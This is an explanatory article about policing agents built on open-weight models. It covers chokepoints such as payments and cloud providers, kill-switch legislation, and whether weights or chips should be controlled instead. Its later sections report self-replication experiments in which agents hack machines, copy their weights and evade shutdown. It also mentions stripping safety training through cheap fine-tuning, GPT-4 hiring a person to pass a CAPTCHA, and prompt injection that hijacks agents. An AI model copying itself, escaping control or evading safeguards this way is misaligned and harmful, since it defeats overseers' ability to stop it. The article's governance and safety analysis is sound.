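# Policing AI agents built from open-weight models through infrastructure chokepoints

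## Open-weight agents and the services they depend on

An AI agent is a language model joined to software and credentials that let it act over many steps without a person approving each one. It can search the web, write to strangers, run programs and spend money. Many agents use models that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps on its own machines, where the company can see each request and refuse it. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained model as a file, so anyone with suitable hardware can download it, alter it and build an agent on it. The developer cannot monitor that agent or switch it off. For governments that want to constrain the agent, one option is to act through the services it needs: rented computers, payments, accounts that require an identity, and a network connection.

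### From weights to a working agent

A language model consists mostly of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights or parameters. A fairly short program combines these numbers with the user's text to compute which piece of text is likely to come next. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights until those predictions become useful. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes training as a large expense that a developer bears once per model generation, while running the model, called inference, costs money with each use. A person who downloads the weights gets the product of the training for free and pays only to run the model.

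"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves it for models whose parameters anyone can download and modify, because many developers who call a release open withhold the training data or part of the code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but the weights are enough to run it or retrain it to behave differently.

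Model weights cannot act on their own. To turn them into an agent, an operator (the person or organisation that sets the agent running and can stop it) adds controlling software, often called a harness, which gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The model produces text that names a tool and an action. The harness carries out the action, returns the result to the model as text and prompts it for the next step. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit. The operator also supplies credentials, such as passwords, access keys and card details, and a machine to run everything on. Running the model on a machine the operator owns or rents is called self-hosting, and it means no model provider can observe or block what the agent does.

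The harness affects what a given set of weights can do. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty-six models in a common harness on fifty security tasks. In each task, an agent reads a report about an intrusion, searches system logs for traces of it and writes a rule to detect it. At the benchmark's usual limit of 70 messages per task, the open-weight DeepSeek-v4-flash ran out of messages on twelve tasks and averaged 0.51 out of 1. When the limit was high enough for it to finish every task, the same weights averaged 0.62. A developer who tests a model before publishing it cannot test it with every harness that strangers will later attach.

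### Why nobody can recall a published model

Each download creates a complete copy that works without contact with the developer, which is why Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals are encoded in the weights, which the downloader now holds. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, can remove them at little cost, and Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military uses, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

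The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from every user at once. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It restored them later that month, after the department lifted the controls. Nobody could suspend an open-weight model that thousands of people keep on their own disks. Grogan counts this as a benefit for a government that holds its own copy, since no vendor can withdraw a capability the state relies on.

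Open-weight models stood close to the best publicly available closed ones in the autumn of 2026. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main repository for such files. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) noted that they were available for independent deployment. When the model first appeared, on 23 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, observed that no open-weight model had previously scored so highly relative to the frontier. This gap in index points does not convert neatly into months. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, but that estimate, cited by Özcan and colleagues, predates all of these models. On some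 tasks the gap has closed. In the test by Garg and colleagues, two open-weight models had the highest scores, 0.74 and 0.72, and the best closed model scored 0.71. Those differences are too small to support a ranking, and the closed models tested, including Claude Opus 5, were older than the ones in Willison's comparison.

Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A developer can make this kind of choice only before publishing the weights.

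### Rules that stop at the developer

One proposed response is to have an authority license agents and their operators. Those approved would form a licensed perimeter, and any agent outside it would be unlicensed. No such regime is in force. The American measures that have advanced furthest concern the companies that develop and host models, and barely address people who run downloaded copies.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models: monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants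 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Under the first deadlines, set in early December, the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

Moonshot has not signed the accord, but several signatories publish open weights, and the models Garg and colleagues tested included some from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The accord could therefore improve the checks before a release, though none of its four layers covers a copy on someone else's machine.

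The AI Kill Switch Act would have more force, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

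Who counts as covered decides how far the bill reaches. Under the draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company must meet all of these conditions:

- it operates a system whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices;
- it offers that system to others through a hosted service or similar interface;
- it and its affiliates took in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

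The bill exempts purely personal, academic or non-commercial use, so it does not cover someone who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on a rented machine for private purposes. A large cloud company that sold access to the same model might be covered, but its kill switch would stop only the copies on its own hardware.

The department would have to consider how developers make model weights available when it revises these definitions each year. A later rule could therefore cover more, perhaps including businesses that run downloaded models. But the department would have to find a self-hosting operator before it could enforce that rule against them.

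The bill's sponsors had a different danger in mind, and in August Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) justified the urgency by citing hacks by "advanced closed-weight models". The best known of these was a July break-in at Hugging Face by an agent that OpenAI was testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not cover even that case, because its definitions exclude structured tests and systems not yet available to outsiders. The FRONTIER Act, a second bipartisan House bill, also deals with developers, covering their risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. In Europe, the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release and, for open-weight models, encourages safeguards before release.

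### Three kinds of unlicensed agent

The agents outside a licensed perimeter would have little in common except that they lack a licence. Many would be lawful but unregistered, such as a student's research assistant, a shop's program for reordering stock, or an agent whose operator lives in a country with no registry. Shutting these out would burden their operators and improve safety only to the extent that it helped expose unlawful agents.

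A misused agent does what its operator wants, which is something harmful, such as fraud. In this case, the police can look for the operator and a court can punish them, but the operator has good reason to hide and to try another provider when one refuses.

An ownerless agent keeps running with no person directing it or able to stop it. Its operator may have died, lost the password or lost control, while payments from an account nobody watches still cover the cost of the machine. Fines and prosecutions have no effect on such an agent, but losing a service it needs, above all the computer it runs on, can end it.

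These kinds of agents are hard to tell apart from the outside. Hugging Face announced in July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and the agent turned out to be part of an OpenAI evaluation. A company that refuses service to an unknown agent will often have to do so before it knows whether a student, a fraudster or no one is running it.

### One purchase, run twice

Suppose an operator wants an agent to find a used camera lens below a set price, email the seller about its condition, and pay by card if the answer is satisfactory. The operator runs the agent twice, first on a GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most of a model's arithmetic) rented from a cloud company, and then entirely on a home computer.

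The choice of model depends on memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places that model in the "3T" class, meaning roughly three trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes, which requires several data-centre GPUs. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters, needs about 14 gigabytes at the same compression, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. In the test by Garg and colleagues, it scored 0.68, level with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6-sol. In this example, the operator uses Qwen3.8-27B for both runs.

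| Company | What it can see with a rented GPU | What changes at home |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository | The download, its time and network address, and any account used | Nothing |
| Cloud provider | The customer's account, hours of use, load on the chip, and where traffic goes; it controls the hardware and can switch it off | Drops out |
| Home internet provider | An encrypted connection to the cloud machine | Sees which addresses the agent contacts, when, and how much data passes, but not the content of encrypted pages |
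| Domain-name service, which turns site names into addresses | The names of the sites the agent looks up | Often the home internet provider runs it |
| Search engine | The queries, and any account or access key | The queries come from a household's address |
| Websites, and the security firms that screen their visitors | The pages requested, the pace of requests, and a data-centre address | They see a household's address |
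| Operator's email provider | The messages, the account's details and each login | Logins come from the home address |
| Seller's email provider | The messages and the address that sent them | Nothing |
| Seller's payment processor and the card network | The card, the amount, the time and the merchant | The processor may see a household's address |
| Operator's card issuer | The cardholder's verified identity and the purchase, plus the cloud rental if the same card paid for it | No rental charge |
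| Seller's bank | The incoming money | Nothing |
| Delivery firm | The name and address on the parcel | Nothing |

No company in the table sees the whole errand. If the model were hosted, its provider would see most of it, including the instruction, the search results, the draft email and the decision to pay. When the operator self-hosts the model, the email company sees a polite question about a lens, with no sure sign that software wrote it, and the card issuer sees an ordinary purchase by a customer it knows.

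Moving the agent home removes only the cloud provider and the rental charge, but the cloud provider was the only company that could stop the computation itself. Each of the other companies can refuse only its own step. Refusing one step can still be enough, since an agent that cannot pay does not get the lens, even if it keeps computing. This is the basis for proposals to treat such services as chokepoints, which are points that many actions must pass through and where a few firms can refuse them.

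An agent's intermediaries are the companies whose services it needs to act. They fall into four groups, including cloud providers and payment companies. Cloud providers rent out the machines and can turn them off, but people disagree about how much these providers should have to learn about their customers. Payment companies include banks, card networks, processors and the exchanges that convert digital currency into ordinary money. Many of them are already subject to know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to verify its customers' identities before serving them.

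Platforms that check identity, such as email services, marketplaces and social networks, decide who may open an account and what proof to require, from a working phone number to a passport. Network companies (internet providers, domain registrars, and firms that carry and filter traffic) can cut off a machine or make a site hard to reach. But they mostly see addresses and traffic volumes, which seldom reveal what an agent is for.

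## The case for policing agents through infrastructure

Banks, cloud companies and platforms already refuse some customers. Supporters of downstream enforcement want to extend this practice to AI agents, constraining what agents do through the companies whose services they use. In September 2025, for example, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* proposed controlling agents through their access to money. Its author, Peter Denton, works in payments operations at the Bank of England and was writing on its staff blog, where posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the Bank's.

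Denton starts from existing proposals to control advanced chips. Such controls are practical because officials can count chips, detect them and deny them to a buyer, and because few companies make them. But chip controls mainly affect training, and Denton expects controlling existing models to become about as important. A trained model can still gain abilities when someone gives it better instructions or connects it to tools, a process the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". Money is one such tool, which an agent can use to hire people, buy advertising or rent more computers to copy itself onto. Denton gives the example of GPT-4, which in 2023 hired a person through the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep software out.

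Denton argues that financial activity has the same useful properties as chips, in that it is quantifiable, concentrated, detectable and excludable. A payment has an amount and leaves a record, and it usually passes through one of a few large institutions, which can decline it. Laws on money laundering and sanctions already require these institutions to watch for illegal payments and block them. If agents come to rely on the same institutions, cutting off the agents' access could serve as a kill switch. This would fill a gap, because no developer can switch off an open-weight agent.

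### Why networks concentrate

Denton takes the idea of concentration from *Weaponized Interdependence*, in which the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) studied how states use global networks to coerce others. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. In simple models of growth, a newcomer is more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. If the chance is proportional to the number of ties, a bank with 200 is a hundred times as likely to attract the next newcomer as a bank with two. Users also gain from joining a service that others already use, so a rival has to persuade many of them to move at once.

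SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks, grew this way. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and banks had come to depend on it.

Farrell and Newman distinguish two powers that a government gains from having authority over such a hub. The panopticon effect is the power to collect the information that passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or penalise others' use of the hub.

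A government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. In finance, the United States and its allies had both, so they could observe others and cut them off. On the internet, the United States could observe on an enormous scale, but no institution could make its technology companies cut others off. A government that wants to exclude agents would therefore need a law that lets someone order companies to refuse them service, even if only a few companies provide it.

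Farrell and Newman's cases also differ from Denton's. A bank under sanctions has a name and an address and is known to other banks, whereas an agent can act through the ordinary account of the person who runs it.

### What the argument needs

Denton's argument depends on four premises: agents need shared services to do anything of consequence, only a few firms provide those services, those firms can recognise an agent and refuse it, and hindering agents is worthwhile even when it doesn't stop them.

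Denton writes that "AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. This is plausible for an agent that hires workers or rents data-centre chips, but less so for one that breaks into other people's computers or spreads propaganda from free accounts, since such an agent may never make a payment. The premise that agents need services covers these cases only if it includes accounts and network connections, whose providers often know less about their customers than financial firms do. The premise would also have to hold as the economy changes. For instance, Denton accepts that agents could hold cryptocurrency, but expects them to need regulated exchanges to convert it.

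The claim that few firms provide the services is strongest for card networks and messaging between banks. It does not hold for every market. Oil, for example, has too many suppliers for any single point of control, according to Farrell and Newman. For computing power, whether providers can block an operator depends on what else the operator can use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates refusal by cloud providers as deployable now, but notes that customers can move to a provider in a less regulated country and that refusal does not affect machines on their own premises. Chokepoints therefore work only where a few firms hold most of the market and the alternatives are scarce or much worse.

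Companies' ability to refuse service is well established. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms grant access to hosted models by account or project, and such platforms have explicit procedures for revoking it. Recognising an agent is much harder, and this is the weakest part of the argument. A payment is detectable in Denton's sense, but a company may be unable to tell that an agent made it. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A card issuer would have little reason to notice a grocery bill of that size. Even when a company recognises an agent, it still has to work out whether the agent is doing anything wrong.

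One way around this is to make agents identify themselves. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or organisation, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. Under this default-deny rule, an organisation refuses any agent without a valid credential, so it doesn't have to judge each agent's intentions. The rule works best on a channel that only agents use, because where people can enter without a credential, an unregistered agent can try to pass as a person.

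The premises also have to hold for the same service. Farrell and Newman cite figures showing that about 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of internet traffic between continents, so that part of the network is highly concentrated. But a cable operator cannot tell from encrypted traffic whether an agent sent it.

In Denton's view, enforcement can be imperfect as long as networks are centralised enough "to impose adequate frictions on undesired behaviour". Suppose an agent runs a fraudulent shop that takes $300 before the payment company closes its account, and opening another account costs $20. Each account then yields $280. If stricter checks raise the cost of opening an account to $150, the yield falls to $150 and the fraud probably continues on a smaller scale. At $350, the operator loses money on every account. The argument therefore depends on the added cost being large compared with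 the gain, and on the operator being unable to avoid it by going elsewhere. It also assumes that the operator cares about the cost, which someone bent on sabotage may not. The same checks also burden lawful customers, and that burden must be weighed against the harm the checks prevent.

### Tools for recognising and answering for agents

The weak point of this position is that agents are hard to recognise, and much of the technical work on it tries to fix this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, January 2025) proposes systems outside the agent that would shape its dealings with others. It compares them to traffic lights and speed cameras, which work on everyone who uses the road, whereas training changes the individual driver. Similarly, training a model to behave well does not assure a shop that a person will answer for an illegal order.

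Chan and colleagues give this infrastructure three functions:

- **Attribution** connects actions and other information to a particular agent or person. One tool is identity binding, which links an agent to a legal person much as a number plate links a car to its keeper.
- **Shaping interactions** covers how agents deal with websites, people and each other. One tool is an agent channel, a separate route into a service that keeps agents' traffic apart from everyone else's.
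- **Detecting and remedying harm** applies once something has gone wrong. One tool is an incident-reporting system, through which people and other agents can report what an agent did to them.

If a malicious message were spreading from one agent to the next, a company could close its agent channel and keep serving its human customers. To attract agents to the channel, the company could let them make more requests per minute there than on its ordinary website. In early 2025 agents still struggled with websites designed for people, but Chan and colleagues warned that agents would have less reason to use a separate channel once they could use those sites easily. They also acknowledged that agents' traffic is hard to separate from that of other software, partly because an agent can write a program to act for it.

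Incident reports matter more for self-hosted agents. Chan and colleagues concede that no intermediary can monitor what an agent does on its operator's own machine, so the evidence has to come from those it deals with. For example, the seller of the camera lens could report a fraudulent payment even though nobody saw the agent plan it. But a report about an anonymous agent may contain too little information to act on, and attackers could flood the system with false reports.

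### What companies will build without being told

Companies already have commercial reasons to build some of these tools. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, published by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan expects companies to provide most of what agents need. Users want spending limits and a way to undo mistakes, so developers will offer them. Website owners want to keep out spam and still accept purchases, so they will find ways to tell welcome agents from unwelcome ones.

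The incentive is weaker where the harm falls on people outside the transaction. Chan imagines several businesses using the same company's agent to manage their stock. An attacker could plant one hidden instruction on a supplier's website and hijack all their agents. Pooled monitoring might reveal the pattern, and a shared circuit breaker could restrict the agents until someone fixed the fault. But few customers choose an agent for its effect on the whole system, and competitors may be reluctant to share data. Finance had a similar problem. The US Securities and Exchange Commission standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 stock market crash, and the body that watches for risks across the American financial system was created after the 2008 crisis.

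Chan nevertheless recommends only a modest role for government at first. The state is clearly needed for only one task, which is giving companies a way to check official identity documents so that an agent can prove whom it represents. For systemic risk, security, fair treatment of different agents and compatibility between systems, Chan would have governments monitor developments and step in if private provision fails. This approach does not fully address the policing of unlicensed agents, because a shop gains little from stopping an agent that pays its bills but harms someone else.

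Payment companies have meanwhile begun to build incompatible systems for identifying agents. Munday (2026), in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, another post on the Bank of England's staff blog, notes that some standards work only with particular card networks. Munday asks whether a central body should mandate agent identity, as the authorities do with know-your-customer rules. Munday assumes that a human always deploys an agent and remains legally responsible for it. Having a responsible human makes registration simpler in principle, but an ownerless agent may have nobody left to update its record or answer a warning.

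The Bank has moved some way in this direction. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, its deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and might need more sophisticated rules on accountability. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden also raised the possibility of kill switches, but these would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse, rather than shut out one suspect agent.

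### Denton's measures and the claim of reversibility

Denton's own list is closer to a system for policing individual agents. It would create a second tier of the financial system for them, while people kept their existing control over their own money. The possible measures are:

- mandatory registration of wallets, or accounts, that agents control;
- tighter management of the programming interfaces through which software reaches financial services;
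- restrictions on what an agent's wallet may pay for, or caps on the number or value of its payments;
- systems that flag unusual payments by agents and pass them on for review;
- emergency powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

Denton leaves open who would hold these powers. A central bank might control the emergency measures when financial stability was at risk, and consumer regulators might oversee the register. Alternatively, a new authority for agents could hold all the powers.

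Most of these measures would work best on agents whose operators comply. In the lens example, an agent given a registered wallet with a $200 cap could not spend $2,000 by mistake, but if the operator gave it an ordinary card instead, the bank would apply the limits meant for a person. The emergency power could in principle reach unregistered agents too, but only after a bank had identified the accounts they were using.

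Denton also recommends these measures because governments could reverse them. He calls the approach "reversible unhobbling", which means giving an agent access to a tool on terms that let someone revoke it. If fears about agents prove exaggerated, regulators can raise the caps or drop them. Reversibility also helps with open-weight agents, because a bank can freeze a dangerous agent's account even though nobody can recall the model it runs on. The argument is strong when people disagree about how dangerous agents will become, since a government can act before the question is settled and correct itself later.

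However, the refusal has to continue for as long as the danger does, because the weights remain available and the operator can try again with another account. Restoring access after a mistaken refusal does not repair the damage it caused, such as a missed wage payment. Freezing an account also leaves the agent's earlier actions in place, so Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which would cancel those actions where possible, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. They acknowledge that some actions, such as physical harm, cannot be rolled back.

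Policing agents through infrastructure can also have effects that are hard to reverse. Farrell and Newman expect that the more a government exploits its control of a hub, the more others will look for ways to leave, and users who build an alternative may not return when the restrictions end. Chan and colleagues warn that those who stay could become locked in. Their example is the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks. It lets any network claim a route without proof, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version, because much of the benefit comes only when enough others adopt it. A badly designed register of agents could last for the same reason, once banks and shops had built their systems around it.

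## The case that weights or chips must be controlled instead

An agent that runs on computers it has broken into doesn't need a cloud account, so cloud companies get no chance to refuse it one. Some researchers conclude that governments have to act earlier, by controlling either a model's weights before the developer publishes them or the chips that run the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, described a scenario behind this view in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In it, agents under nobody's control earn or steal money, spend it on computing power, run more copies of themselves and hide from anyone who tries to shut them down.

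METR estimated that agents would collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of the proceeds of business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Agents have no legal identity, which could make it harder for them to buy data-centre chips, but METR expected them to get past basic customer checks. They could also use gaming graphics cards, which by METR's estimate supplied about a tenth of the computing power then available for running models.

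METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, though its researchers disagreed about how likely it was. The 5 percent share of the fraud market is an assumption. A share that size could pay for a large population of agents, but the assumption gives no reason to think that agents would win it from the criminals already in the market.

At the time, no model could carry out the whole scenario. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the separate skills it requires, such as obtaining resources and staying on a machine for a long time. They found no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

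### Palisade's copying experiment

A year later, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested breaking in and copying as one continuous task (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The researchers connected a machine running an agent to a second machine with a deliberately insecure website. They told the agent to break into the second machine, copy its own weights and harness there, and start the copy. The agent worked without human help, and a run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

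The best open-weight result came from Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single data-centre GPU. The team also tested a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, in a three-step chain. At each step, a copy from the previous step attacked a new target with a different weakness.

| Model and step | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when the model did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first step | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
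| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first step | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second step | 114 | 0 | 10 | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third step | 421 | 327 | 6 | 6% |

The second and third steps started from saved copies of earlier successes, so the chance of completing all three is the product of the success rates at each step. For the larger model, that would be about one in a thousand at the first attempt, even without refusals. An agent that can try again has a much better chance. At the second step, agents took full control of the target in 94 percent of runs, but most of them then failed while moving or starting the model. Air and colleagues attribute many of the later failures to slow transfers and full context windows (the limit on how much text a model can handle at once), which better software could reduce.

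In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain from a single instruction. Starting on a machine in Canada, it copied itself to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. This proves that a chain is possible, but one completed run is little evidence of how often a chain would succeed.

The team also ran the first step with closed models, to estimate what open-weight models might do as they catch up. The closed models had to copy Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the runs it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent.

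Real targets would be harder to find and break into. Each test website had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where a real site would rarely keep them. The agents were also told which machine to attack, and that machine had a GPU with enough memory to run the model. Few servers on the internet have such a GPU, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding those that an agent can reach and break into.

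Palisade's agents were also following instructions. Other researchers have prompted models to try copying themselves by, for example, telling them that they would be replaced. But Air and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Palisade's results are therefore more relevant to a criminal releasing such an agent than to an agent escaping by itself.

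### Why there is no single off switch

A copy of an agent that carries its own weights runs entirely on the machine it occupies, so it needs nothing from a model company once the transfer is complete. In a minority of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which could have refused the download, but most copies brought the weights with them.

The cloud provider can still turn off the machine, but someone has to notice the intruder first, because the provider's customer is the victim of the break-in, whose identity and payments are legitimate. Each copy in Palisade's test took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Large model files and busy GPUs are also normal at any firm that works with AI.

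Turning off one machine leaves the other copies running, and they can replace the one that was lost. Suppose a population of agents would double every three days if left alone, or grow by about 26 percent a day. Defenders would have to remove more than 21 percent of the copies every day to shrink it. If they cut a million copies to a hundred and then stopped, the population could be back at a million in about 40 days, provided that enough vulnerable machines remained. Enforcement could keep the number low, but it would have to continue until no copies were left.

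*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, concludes that rogue replication "sits at the edge of what deployment-side governance can address". One reason is that no authority could enforce a shutdown across all the systems an agent's copies occupy. Investigators might still trace the copies to the organisation that first deployed the agent, even though nobody there still oversees them.

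The need for a GPU narrows the choice of targets, but that need may not last. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, though slowly, by dividing it among 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. They also simulated a network of eight such devices and released an agent on one of them. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the agent reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could complete individual steps but not the full sequence.

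So the models that fit on cheap devices could not yet spread, and the one that could was larger. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They thought a replicator of this kind would spread slowly, taking days to double in number. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had told the agents to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. The objection is fair about breaking in, but it does not affect the finding that a useful model can run on hardware that no cloud company or chip regulator watches.

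### Whether agents could buy their way to scale

Critics of the replication scenario reply that crime may be hard to stop, but that it is easier to stop agents from spending the proceeds on computing power. The more copies there are, the more machines they need and the more visible they become.

Rental prices support this. Air and colleagues put the cost of the GPU that ran Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. An income of $200 million a year, in line with METR's estimate, would pay for about 11,000 to 23,000 of them running around the clock. Few customers place orders of that size, and agents that split the order among many accounts would face customer checks on each one. But a single GPU costs less than $50 a day and would attract little attention.

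Defenders of the scenario have answered that untracked chips are scattered around the world and that agents could work in many small, separate groups. They concede that governments could probably keep such agents from using most of the chip supply, but maintain that finding and stopping every agent would be hard, even with a concerted effort. Controlling purchases could therefore keep a population of agents small and poorly funded, which would prevent a good deal of fraud. It would offer much less protection if a few copies of a highly capable model could do catastrophic harm.

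### Restricting what developers release

That last possibility leads some researchers to conclude that such a model should never exist. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running the finished model takes only a few. Few organisations have enough GPUs for training, and governments can find them. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Keeping the weights private would not fully solve the problem, because a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

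Under Barnett's plan, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and verify each other's compliance. Barnett would also restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer these buyers towards cloud services, which would give cloud companies more power to refuse customers. People could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. The plan therefore does little about fraud or hacking by agents built on models that are already public.

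Controls on computing may also work only for a limited time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a training run that once needed 10,000 GPUs would need about 1,100 at the slow rate and three at the fast one. Barnett accepts that the controls would probably fail if this continued, and would restrict some AI research to slow these improvements. Barnett also admits that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, and treats this as a reason to act early.

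An earlier paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), listed measures that a halt might require and graded their readiness. Limiting the open release of models with high-risk capabilities faces no technical hurdle and is essential to most of the plans it examined. But models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous uses, chips that report their own location, and controls on consumer computers all received the lowest grade, which was for ideas without a working prototype.

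A limit on releases is easy to carry out, but getting countries to agree on one is hard. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which an American rule would not bind. A limit would cap how capable future unlicensed agents could become only if every country with a leading developer took part.

Barnett and colleagues concede that once a rogue system has spread, tracking it down could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". Their emergency measures range from strict identity checks at cloud, financial and online work platforms to shutting down parts of the electrical grid. Supporters of downstream enforcement also propose identity checks, but Barnett and colleagues would use them to slow the spread of a system that earlier controls had failed to prevent.

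### Accepting releases and governing the chips

Barnett and colleagues want control over both weights and chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, agrees about chips but would let developers keep publishing weights. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, compares weights to encryption software, whose export the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s. Files are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects made in very few factories.

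Gomes also argues that restrictions on releases would fall hardest on poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer GPUs, so many governments can use advanced AI on their own terms only by downloading a model someone else trained. Keeping weights private also would not remove the danger of fine-tuning. Researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to strip the safety training from one of its closed models with ten examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI could, however, have refused the job or closed the account.

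The central claim is that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards providers that nobody monitors. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under eight months, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence is indirect, since neither case involves a ban on open releases. The smuggling also counts against Gomes's remedy, which depends on knowing where chips are.

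That remedy would add a security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to each new AI chip. The processor would check how the chip is used and could enforce rules on it. Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs. They would also have to check in with a licensing authority periodically or lose some capability. The most capable models would run only in registered installations, so unauthorised copies would not work.

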